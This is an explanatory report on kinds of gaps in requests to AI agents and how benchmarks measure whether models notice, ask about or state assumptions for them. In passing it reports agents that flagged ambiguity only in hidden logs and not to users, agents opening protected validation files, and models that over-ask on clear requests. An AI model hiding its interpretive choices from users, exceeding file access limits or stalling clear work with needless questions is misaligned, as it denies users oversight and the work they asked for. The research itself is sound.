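# Types of underspecification in user requests and how well language models detect each

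## Four types of gap in a request and how to tell them apart

A request is an instruction that a person gives in ordinary language to an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools such as a file system, a database or an email account. People seldom write down everything the agent needs to do the task as they intend. The agent can find some of the missing information itself by opening a folder or reading earlier messages. When it can't, it has to ask the user or adopt a default, which is a value or interpretation it chooses without telling the user.

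Consider the request "Clean up the old client records and send Sam a summary." A colleague in the same office would probably find nothing odd in it. An agent with access to the client database faces at least five open matters:

- "Clean up" may mean delete the records or correct the errors in them.
- The firm employs two people called Sam.
- The request gives no cut-off date for "old".
- The user would want a backup before any record disappears, but did not mention one.
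- The user may not have decided what the firm will use the records for.

The two meanings of "clean up" and the two Sams are both examples of one type, ambiguity. The absent date is a missing parameter, the backup is an unstated preference, and the undecided use of the records is an unformed goal.

### What counts as a gap

A gap is a piece of information that a request leaves open and that changes which result would be right. A request is underspecified if it has at least one gap. The example request also leaves open the font of the summary and the order in which the agent opens the files, but these aren't gaps because they don't change which result would be right. Every instruction leaves countless details like these open, and an agent that asked about all of them would never start the task.

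Whether a gap exists also depends on what else the agent can see. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), a paper on software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together do not settle which sequence of actions the user intended. On this definition, the same sentence can be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. The agent can tell who "Sam" is if the address book lists only one, and what "old" means if it can read a retention policy that sets the limit at seven years. Anyone judging whether an agent should have asked therefore needs to look at everything it had access to, including tool descriptions and tool results.

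Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones, offer a way to make the definition countable. A language model picks out each piece of information in a task description and gives it two scores, each of them 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is the damage that a wrong value would do to the task. Guessability is the agent's chance of recovering the right value without being told. The two combine as

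priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of a required output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An input file the agent could find by listing the directory scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A value that follows from a universal convention scores 0, so omitting it hardly counts as a gap under the definition above.

These scores are only a model's estimates, so Pu and colleagues then delete the information and run agents on the shortened request several times. They call the deletion outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the end states differ, and benign if all runs reach the same successful end state. They also set aside a fourth group, called new tasks. For example, cutting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a valid request for all users. Agents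 that follow it fail the original task but have read the shortened request correctly, so an evaluator who expected a clarifying question would be penalizing them for a correct reading.

The method produced 233 shortened versions from 13 office tasks. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. These proportions don't show how often ordinary omissions matter, because the method favours information that looks critical and hard to guess. The classification also depends on the agents in the trials. A divergent case might be benign for an agent that guesses better or can open more files.

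### "Ambiguity" and "underspecification" in the literature

Philosophers of language and linguists use "ambiguity" more narrowly than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), the term covers words and phrases with more than one meaning, such as "bat". A general term instead has a single meaning that fits different cases, as "aunt" applies to both a mother's sister and a father's sister. Similarly, when someone with three sisters says they will visit one of their sisters, the meaning is clear even though the sentence doesn't specify which sister.

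*Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* describes the best-known test for ambiguity, the test by contradiction, which asks whether someone could truthfully affirm and deny the same sentence about the same situation. "Bat" passes because a wooden club is a bat in one sense and not in the other, while "aunt" fails because a mother's sister cannot be both an aunt and not an aunt. "Clean up" also passes, though less neatly than "bat". If an assistant deleted half of the client records and left every error in the rest, a manager could truthfully say both that the assistant cleaned up the records and that it did not.

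Research on language models has not settled on one usage, and the same two words appear in at least four arrangements:

- *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) takes underspecification as the wider notion. Every ambiguous sentence is also underspecified, since some information outside the sentence would decide between its readings, but an underspecified sentence may have only one reading.
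- Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, a benchmark of some 12,000 queries put to language models, use "ambiguity" as the general term and include under it queries that merely lack a date or a place.
- Pu and colleagues treat the two as separate. In their terms a semantically ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each with a complete answer, while an underspecified request lacks something without which nobody can solve it. Their own labels do not keep to this: they sort underspecified requests by "ambiguity class".
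- She and colleagues locate ambiguity in language itself, and underspecification in the relation between a query and its context.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, comes close to the first arrangement. It uses "task underspecification" as the umbrella term, with ambiguity and missing information as its two forms.

The usage here follows the first arrangement and adds She and colleagues' point about context. "Underspecification" covers all four types. "Ambiguity" means only the lexical or referential kind, so a request with a missing date is underspecified but not ambiguous. Readers of the original papers will need to translate their terms, especially in CLAMBER, where an "ambiguous" query may contain no word with two meanings.

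### The four types

Lexical ambiguity is present when a word or phrase in the request has more than one meaning that fits. "Clean up" is the obvious instance in the example, and "old client records" is a less obvious one. It could mean client records that are old, or the records of old clients, i.e., people who no longer buy from the firm. Linguists call this syntactic ambiguity, because the readings differ in how the words group together and not in what any single word means. It still belongs with lexical ambiguity under the definition above because, as with "clean up", the two readings lead an agent to different sets of files.

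A word is ambiguous only if more than one of its meanings fits the request. Most common words have several dictionary senses, but the rest of the sentence usually rules out all but one. In the example, "records" clearly doesn't mean gramophone discs.

Referential ambiguity occurs when a name, pronoun or description could refer to more than one thing. Some of these cases are not ambiguous in the strict philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "Jane's sister will come to visit", said when Jane has several sisters, as an example of loose talk of ambiguity, though the same entry uses "referential ambiguity" for a pronoun in a Thomas Pynchon novel. The loose sense is the useful one for someone building an agent, because the agent has several candidates and the one the user meant can't be identified from the text.

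A missing parameter is a value that the task requires but the request does not give. For example, a tool that deletes records by age needs a date, a message needs a recipient, and a route needs a starting point. This type is distinctive because the requirement comes from outside the sentence. "Delete the old records" is grammatical and clear enough, and only the tool's list of required inputs shows that it is incomplete.

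An unstated preference is something the user wants or forbids, and could say if asked, but did not say. It includes unstated limits on what the agent may do. The backup in the example is one, and a rule that no client's home address may leave the firm would be another. Unlike a missing parameter, an unstated preference does not stop the agent from acting. The deletion runs, the tool reports success, and the user finds out afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example: "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat should come cooked or raw. A customer who receives it raw will complain in a restaurant but not at a butcher's shop, and in each place the preference is so obvious to the speaker that saying it would seem strange.

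An unformed goal is one that the user has not yet settled, so they have no ready answer to a direct question about it. Suppose the user has not decided whether the firm will use its records to win back former clients or reduce the personal data it holds. The agent should correct addresses and delete little for the first purpose, but delete a great deal for the second. Asking "Do you want me to delete the records or correct them?" would work if the only problem were the double meaning of "clean up". But a user with no settled purpose will either not know or pick an answer more or less at random, and the agent will then treat that answer as an instruction.

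### A sorting test

The four types differ in where the missing information lies. It may lie in competing readings of the text, in what the task or tool requires, or in the user's mind, or it may not exist yet. Asking the following four questions in order will sort most gaps.

1. Can someone who knows the context write out two or more readings of the text, each of them a definite instruction that fits? If so, the gap is an ambiguity, and the missing information is a choice among readings that the text already supplies.
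2. With one reading fixed, does the task or a tool still need a value that nobody has given? If so, the gap is a missing parameter.
3. With every required value in place, could the user still reject the result for a reason that they could have given beforehand? If so, the gap is an unstated preference.
4. If someone asked the user directly, would the user have no answer to give? If so, the goal is unformed.

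In the same example, "send" does not specify email or the office chat. Both are ways of sending in the same sense of the word, so "send" is not ambiguous under the first question, but the channel is a missing parameter because the agent has to call one tool or the other. The agent can write the summary without being told how long it should be, since a summary of any length is still a summary. If Sam only ever reads half a page and the user knows it, the length is an unstated preference.

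A word such as "handle" is harder to classify. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request for money, and the agent pays some overdue tickets. It could instead have rejected the request or notified the user. These are possible actions rather than meanings of "handle", which is a general word like "aunt", and the list of them is open-ended. It seems better here to skip the first question and ask whether the user has a particular outcome in mind. If so, the gap is an unstated preference. If the user wrote "handle" because they had not thought about the outcome, the goal is unformed.

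Someone other than the user can answer the first two questions from the text, the context and the tool's documentation. The last two require the user's reply, because a user with a firm preference and a user with none may write the same sentence. A dataset of written requests with no user behind them can therefore have reliable labels for ambiguity and missing parameters, but its labels for the other two types are guesses about a hypothetical user's preferences.

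One request can contain several gaps, and one gap may depend on another. In the example, the user's purpose determines whether the agent should delete or correct, and the cut-off date matters much less if the agent is only correcting spelling. When the answers depend on each other like this, the order of the test should be used only to sort the gaps, not to decide which question to ask first.

### Vague words

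"Old" is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers measure a word's vagueness by its borderline cases, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A client record from 1998 is old and one from last week is not, but two sensible people could disagree about some records in between, and one person might give different answers on different days.

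More context narrows the range but does not remove it. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* gives the example of "tall". A man who is tall for his gymnastics club may not be tall for a professional basketball player, but even among professional basketball players, there is no exact height at which "tall" begins to apply. Similarly, an agent may learn that "old" refers to client records at this firm, in this trade, and still not know the cutoff date.

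The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the idea a mathematical form. Suppose that the threshold for "tall" varies, and that its values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man of height *x* counts as tall is then the probability that the threshold lies below *x*:

P(tall) = Φ((*x* − 180) / 5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A man of 175 cm counts as tall with a probability of about 0.16, a man of 180 cm with 0.5, and a man of 185 cm with about 0.84. The curve rises smoothly. A deletion tool has no use for such a curve, because it needs a single date with every record falling on one side or the other. An agent that carries out "clean up the old records" has to replace the slope with a step, and the place where it puts the step is its own choice unless somebody tells it.

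Scholars disagree about whether vagueness is a kind of ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts it as one because a vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones. *Ambiguity and vagueness*, a survey chapter, instead stresses that the two have different causes and need different tools of analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives probably the most useful reason for keeping them apart. The meanings of an ambiguous term are definitely meanings of it, whereas the many ways to make a vague term precise are merely acceptable. For example, a flying mammal is a meaning of "bat", but "five years" is only an acceptable way to make "old" precise.

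Vagueness therefore falls between the types. Like ambiguity, it comes from the wording, but the wording doesn't narrow the meaning to a few possible readings. It becomes a problem when a tool needs an exact value, which the user may have in mind, may have only a rough sense of, or may never have thought about. This report treats a vague word as a missing parameter wherever the task needs a definite cut-off. There is no gap if any reasonable cut-off gives the same result, as when a database contains only records from before 2010 and records from the past month.

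Many vague words also leave open what to measure. A record's age, for example, can be counted from its creation or from the last contact with the client, so a record created twelve years ago for a client who called yesterday is old only by the first measure. This choice has two definite answers, so it is closer to ambiguity than to vagueness. An agent that asks "How many years?" and receives the answer "seven" knows the cutoff but still doesn't know which date to count from.

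### How published schemes divide the same ground

Researchers who build test sets for underspecified requests have mostly drawn up their own categories. The three benchmarks already mentioned each have a scheme, as does *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on requests with deliberately introduced faults. Its four categories of fault are based partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which say that speakers should be relevant, truthful, sufficiently informative and clear. The table lists each scheme's categories, with an example or description of each, and the type or types they correspond to under the definitions above.

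| Scheme | Category | Example or content | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAMBER, by Zhang and colleagues | Unfamiliar | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast", where the model knows of no such product | None; the model lacks knowledge |
| | Contradiction | Sample answers in the prompt fit two different rules | Nearest to missing parameter; the prompt withholds the rule |
| | Lexical | "Tell me about the source of Nile" (the river's origin or a board game) | Lexical or referential ambiguity |
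| | Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" | Referential ambiguity |
| | Whom | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" | Unstated preference, missing parameter or unformed goal |
| | When | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" | Missing parameter or referential ambiguity |
| | Where | "Tell me how to reach New York" | Missing parameter |
| | What | "Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy?" (film, television series or game) | Referential ambiguity |
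| LHAW, by Pu and colleagues | Goal | "Write the summary" (of what, for whom, how long) | Missing parameter or unstated preference |
| | Constraint | "List top customers"; "Book a reasonable flight" | Missing parameter, often behind a vague word; unstated preference |
| | Input | "Use the latest dataset" | Referential ambiguity or missing parameter |
| | Context | "Send the report to the team"; in-house terms and conventions | Any type except unformed goal |
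| AM-Bench, by Huang and colleagues | Goal, ambiguous or missing | A request for "a suitable summary" of a file; a request that names the file and no task | Missing parameter |
| | Context, ambiguous or missing | Several possible data sources; no source or submission tool named | Referential ambiguity; missing parameter |
| | Constraint, ambiguous or missing | A ban of unclear scope; no ban at all | Lexical ambiguity or vagueness; unstated preference |
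| DRIFT-Bench, by Bao and colleagues | Intention | A complete question after an irrelevant remark about the stock market | None |
| | Premise | A question about films from a festival that does not exist | None |
| | Parameter | "How many times did Brazil score during the game?", with the date removed | Missing parameter or referential ambiguity |
| | Expression | "Press bodies" in place of "media sources" | Lexical ambiguity, referential ambiguity and vagueness together |

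The request for gift ideas is the clearest example of a gap that Zhang and colleagues put in one category but that could fit more than one of the definitions above. They class it as missing personal details and propose a clarifying question about the mother's preferences. But an assistant can suggest gifts without knowing anything about the mother, so her tastes are not strictly a parameter. If the user knows that she dislikes perfume and did not say so, that is an unstated preference. People also often ask for gift suggestions because they have no idea what to buy, in which case the goal may be unformed. An assistant cannot tell which of these applies from the request alone.

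Ambiguous names and descriptions also fall into several categories. Zhang and colleagues took part of their lexical category from a collection of ambiguous entity names, so the two Sams would go there, along with words that have two dictionary meanings. An unclear "he" would go under "semantic", and the three versions of *Guardians of the Galaxy* go under "what". All three cases are referential ambiguity, and an agent could resolve each by listing the candidates. The question about Brazil involves an overlap for a different reason. Deleting the date leaves a missing parameter and also makes "the game" an ambiguous description, because it now fits several games.

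The word "constraint" is the most likely to mislead a reader who compares results. Pu and colleagues use it for thresholds, filters, time ranges and methods, so the cut-off date for "old" is a constraint. Huang and colleagues use it for permitted actions, access, approval and what the agent must preserve, so the backup is a constraint but the cut-off date is not. Constraints in the first sense are mostly missing parameters, and those in the second are mostly unstated preferences. The meaning of "context" also varies, since the name of the right input file counts as "input" in LHAW and as "context" in AM-Bench.

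None of the four schemes has a category for the unformed goal, although two have one called "goal" and a third has "intention". This follows from how the requests were made. Pu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues all start with a complete task and then remove, blur or add something. The right answer exists throughout, and in LHAW a simulated user holds the deleted text and supplies it when the agent asks about it. Because a goal missing from these requests is one that someone has removed, a good score on the "goal" category is no evidence about users who haven't yet decided what they want.

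AM-Bench adds a second axis by giving each domain an ambiguous and a missing version, but this axis concerns wording more than type. In an office task from LHAW, for example, the original request specifies sky blue header cells with an exact colour code. One altered version drops the colour entirely, another asks for "a specific shade of blue", and a third asks for "an appropriate color". The agent lacks the exact colour in all three, though the last two give it something to act on. Huang and colleagues' missing-constraint version of a scheduling task goes further. It drops the ban on opening protected files and also invites the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", so an agent that opens those files has followed an invitation as well as overlooked a gap.

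Two of the faults in DRIFT-Bench fall outside the four types. Bao and colleagues define a flaw of intention as a goal that the agent cannot recover from the user's words. This resembles an unformed goal, but their examples are different. In one, the user muses about technology stocks and then asks a complete question about how many nations won no silver medals, which an agent does well to answer without asking anything. A flaw of premise is a false statement in the request, such as a reference to a film festival that does not exist, and the right response is to correct it. Bao and colleagues also classify earlier benchmarks, and they list CLAMBER as covering expression flaws only, although by their definitions the request for a route to New York with no starting point would be a parameter flaw.

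## How to measure whether a model noticed a gap

Suppose an agent sends the summary of client records to one of the two people called Sam. An evaluator can see that it didn't ask which Sam the user meant. Whether it realised that there were two is harder to establish. Researchers use three different measurements here, and papers often call all of them detection:

- Recognition: the evaluator shows the model a request and asks whether anything in it is missing or unclear.
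- Asking: the evaluator hands over the request as ordinary work and counts the runs in which the agent asks the user for information. This share is the clarification rate.
- Stating an assumption: the agent goes ahead, and the evaluator checks whether it told the user what it had assumed, e.g., that "Sam" meant the one in accounts.

A high recognition score is evidence that a model can find gaps when told to look. That helps a builder who plans to add a separate check before the agent starts work, but it doesn't show that the agent will look on its own. The clarification rate measures how often the agent asks about a gap. A low rate is only weak evidence that the model missed the gaps, since a model asked to email Sam may notice two Sams and pick one without asking. A stated assumption shows that the model registered a choice and lets the user object, though possibly after the agent has sent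 the email.

A correct result is not evidence that a model noticed a gap. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites while receiving images from the user's point of view, includes 28 tasks in which the agent may need to ask which item the user means. Four models finished 78 of 112 runs with the right item. In 69 of those 78, at least two items that called for different actions still matched the request when the agent chose. The agent had received an answer from the user in only three.

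### Recall, false alarms and precision

If every request in a test set carries a label, "gap" or "clear", the evaluator can treat the model's response as a prediction of the label. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for whole runs, so that an agent which asks at any point counts as having predicted a gap. Three ratios then describe the model:

- recall = requests with a gap that raised an alarm / all requests with a gap
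- false-alarm rate = clear requests that raised an alarm / all clear requests
- precision = alarms on requests with a gap / all alarms

An "alarm" is a verdict of "underspecified" in a recognition test and a question to the user in a test of asking.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 200 have a gap. A model with 70% recall flags 140 of them. If it also flags half of the 800 clear requests, it adds 400 false alarms. Only 140 of its 540 flags are then correct, a precision of 26%, and a user who had to answer every flag would find about three in four pointless.

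Precision depends heavily on how common gaps are. If *p* is the share of requests with a gap, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Test sets usually seem to contain a far higher proportion of underspecified requests than everyday use does, and nobody has shown otherwise, so precision measured on a test set probably overstates the model's precision in everyday use. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't have this problem, and evaluators should report both.

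Accuracy, the share of all requests that the model classifies correctly, has the same weakness as precision. In the illustrative set, an agent that never asks is right about all 800 clear requests and scores 80%. Measuring only the clarification rate on underspecified requests has the opposite problem, because an agent that always asks scores 100%. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to ask, plots the two measures against each other and finds that methods with similar asking rates on vague instructions can differ substantially in accuracy once the test includes clear ones.

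### Recognition without questions

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) most directly compares whether models recognize a gap with whether they ask about it. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of trivia-style questions in which annotators marked those with several valid answers, such as "Who was the president?", where the answer depends on the year. In this sample, 575 questions were ambiguous in the dataset's broad sense and 425 were clear.

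Ten models took two tests. In the first, the prompt explained what an ambiguous question is and asked for a verdict, a reason and a list of interpretations. In the second, the models only had to answer the question, and another model, GPT-5 nano, checked each response for a clarifying question. The table gives the results in percent. The false-alarm column is 100 minus the accuracy that Su and Cardie report on clear questions.

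| Model | Recognition: recall | Recognition: false alarms | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
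| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none responded to more than 5% of them with a clarifying question. Su and Cardie conclude that models detect the ambiguity but don't show it, and suspect that training rewards direct answers.

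The second half of that conclusion is well supported for these models. The first half needs more care, because a model that called questions ambiguous at random would have equal recall and false-alarm rates. Qwen2.5-14B comes close, with 69.7% recall and 68.2% false alarms. The largest gap between the two rates, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is about 24 points. The models also judged versions of the ambiguous questions rewritten to include the missing detail, and GPT-4.1 still called 52% of them ambiguous. Much of the apparent knowledge in the recall figures therefore reflects a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when the prompt raises the possibility.

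GPT-4.1's verdicts have a precision of about 66% in this sample, where more than half of the questions are ambiguous. If one in five requests in actual use had a gap, its precision would be about 27% by the formula above, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate.

Models rarely asked clarifying questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked them slightly more often when a question was clear than when it was ambiguous.

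Su and Cardie then repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they did not reliably help models recognise ambiguity. Recall fell for six models and rose for four, while eight of the ten got better at identifying clear questions. GPT-4o's recall dropped from 80% to 62%, and its false-alarm rate dropped from 62% to 36%. Su and Cardie's interpretation is that models mostly take the presence of passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't check how many answers the text supports.

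AmbigQA counts a question as clear if it has one interpretation in light of the retrieved passages. A model without those passages lacked part of the basis for the label, so some of its false alarms may have been reasonable.

Adding retrieved text also made the models ask for clarification less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clarification rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Haiku's rate on clear questions fell further, from 5.4% to 0.5%, so a larger share of its clarification requests concerned ambiguous questions. Agents routinely read files, search results and tool output, so a recognition test on the request alone may not predict how they behave when given that material.

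A model can also correctly flag a question as ambiguous for the wrong reason. Su and Cardie used GPT-5 to classify models' explanations for the ambiguous questions they had recognised, then compared the results with the types that humans assigned. Almost all models assigned "identity", where several people or things share a name, more often than humans did, and to a lesser extent "version", as with several films of the same story. This report classes both as referential ambiguity. The models assigned "scope", where the question leaves the level of detail open, less often than humans did. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. A model that flags this question because it suspects two wars share the name would be credited with recognising the ambiguity, but its clarifying question would be useless. An evaluator who wants to know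 whether a model noticed a particular gap should therefore read its explanation as well as its verdict.

All of these models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. The study is good evidence that a model's ability to recognize a gap can differ from its tendency to ask about it, but it gives little basis for estimating the size of that difference in a current model.

### Stated assumptions

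The test of asking that Su and Cardie used has no category for a model that answers and says which reading it chose. Such a response counts as an ordinary answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, adapted the method to fill this hole. They studied deep research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report with citations, and sorted each run into one of three categories:

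- Unaware: the agent answers with no sign that it recognised anything missing.
- Assume: it recognises that something is missing, states one or more assumptions and answers on that basis.
- Ask: it asks the user for clarification and does not answer.

Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out by having three junior researchers use one such agent for two weeks and revise any query whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. Of these first queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then used a language model to remove the same three kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks or make it vague, one kind at a time and all three at once.

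The table gives the percentage of runs in each category when the query had lost everything that applied to it.

| Agent | Benchmark | Unaware | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 87.2 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 86.1 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 48.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 74.3 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 73.1 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
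| | DeepResearch Bench | 54.7 | 32.6 | 12.6 |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 92.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 84.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 80.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

DR Tulu-8B asked the user a question in only 1% of its runs on DeepResearch Bench but acknowledged the gap in about half of them, so a test that counted only questions would have missed most of the cases where it noticed. Its silence towards the user matters more here than it might elsewhere, because the reports still looked sound. Their scores against the original query's requirements fell by between 26% and 65%, but where Wen and colleagues could check citations, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as they did with the full queries. The detection rates cover only shortened queries, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

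Wen and colleagues tested four conditions (scope, terminology, preference, and all three together), and runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than unaware runs in three of them. They suggest that the difference may come from the omissions themselves. An agent may miss an omission because it is mild, with one plausible reading that the agent supplies easily. The omissions it notices may be those that leave the user's intention most uncertain, so that any assumption is likely to be wrong. The two groups of runs dealt with different queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating an assumption. A fairer test would run the same queries with and without an instruction to state assumptions.

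The scoring also gives no credit to a model for disclosing how it interpreted an unclear query. In one example, the original query concerned trapping nets in the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*, and the shortened version mentioned only "a fungus". DR Tulu-8B said that it would interpret the nets in two related systems, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. That statement shows the user what went wrong, which the user might not notice in an equally bad report without it.

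That benefit depends on where the statement appears. Wen and colleagues classified runs using both the agent's reasoning log and its final answer, but few users read the log. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) examined the two separately for agents that build predictive models from tables of data. In half of the test, the agent has to predict "value", which could mean either of two columns in the table. Five agents built a working model for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. Some acknowledged the ambiguity in their logs, but at most 4% of final answers flagged it in a way that would let the user overrule the choice. An evaluator who wants to claim that an agent keeps its user informed should count only the assumptions that reach the user.

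### Asking when the instructions invite it

Most published clarification rates come from agents that were told, in some form, to ask when something is unclear, so the rates depend on how the instruction was worded. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this effect. Its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests for software projects that human annotators had judged complete enough to work on. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each. An agent received either the full text or the summary, along with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to check carefully that nothing was missing and to skip questions only when sure. The strong one told the agent that its success depended on having all the details. The table gives recall, calculated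 from the share of missed cases, and the false-alarm rate, both in percent.

| Model | Neutral: recall / false alarms | Moderate: recall / false alarms | Strong: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
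| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With no instruction about questions, the models almost never asked any. Encouragement raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's recall from 19% to about 90%, but under the strong instruction it also asked about more than a third of the complete reports. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything under the two firmer instructions. Its recall was 94%, compared with 82% for Claude Sonnet 4. But if one request in five had a gap, about 87% of Claude Sonnet 4's questions would be justified and only about 20% of Llama's, which is no better than picking requests at random. Deepseek-v2 asked less as the instruction to ask got stronger, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model for which a stronger instruction both raised recall substantially and lowered false alarms.

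These figures probably overstate how well the better models would do on ordinary requests. Half of the summaries kept 3% or less of the names and other specific entities in the original report, so a model could recognize a summary by its general vagueness. A request that is missing only a date gives no such signal. On the other hand, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would count as having missed the gap.

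The instructions also blur the line between recognition and asking. "Ask if anything is unclear" leaves it to the agent to raise a gap, whereas an order to check every detail before starting is close to asking the agent to judge whether anything is missing. To measure the unprompted clarification rate, an evaluator has to give the agent a way to ask and say nothing more about it.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one question under either a permissive or a conservative policy. Under the conservative policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in 94% of the tasks with two candidate columns and in none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. But in the other half of the test, where the prompt omitted how the predictions would be scored, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of tasks under the same policy, and GPT-5.4 in none. Under the permissive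 policy, the models asked many more questions in both halves, including many about clear tasks. No combination of model and policy did well on both halves.

How often a model asks questions also depends on the harness, the software that manages its context and tools. Huang and colleagues ran the same models in several harnesses. The models asked questions in 26.6% of runs on average in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. Average rates varied more between harnesses than between models, mainly because of NullClaw. A model's published clarification rate therefore describes its behavior in one harness under one instruction.

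### Whether the question concerned the gap

An agent can ask a question without having noticed the gap. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released up to September 2026 on 74 computer tasks that simulated users had rephrased in their own words, often dropping a requirement. On information-gathering tasks, where most of the dropped requirements were, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked anything in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked over the whole test, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

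Each of those questions would be a success by the usual count if the request happened to have a gap. Li and colleagues also forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, which raised its asking rate on the rephrased requests from 38% to 100%. Task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change within the margin of error.

A stricter measure checks each question against the missing information. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) looks at every point in a search task where the agent asks something. It reports the share of these points where the agent asked the right question, and the share where it also got past that point in the task. The first figure is a kind of precision for individual questions. Calculating it requires a record of exactly what is missing from each request, which a label of "ambiguous" or "clear" doesn't provide.

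### What counts as ground truth

All of these ratios require knowing which requests have gaps. Human judgment is one source of that knowledge. AmbigQA's annotators wrote out the separate questions that each ambiguous question could mean, about 4.3 on average in Su and Cardie's sample. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, annotators confirmed only that the full reports were complete. The summaries count as underspecified because GPT-4o was prompted to leave out whatever an agent would need.

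Judgments of this kind can mark gaps that make no difference to the answer. Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a query about treating atopic dermatitis, but the answer still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score. An agent that didn't mention the omission arguably made no mistake. To guard against this, Stoisser and colleagues have human reviewers and language models apply a checklist to each altered task. The task must have at least two readings that are still reasonable after checking both the prompt and the data. A competent person must act differently depending on which reading they choose, and the alteration must leave the rest of the task intact.

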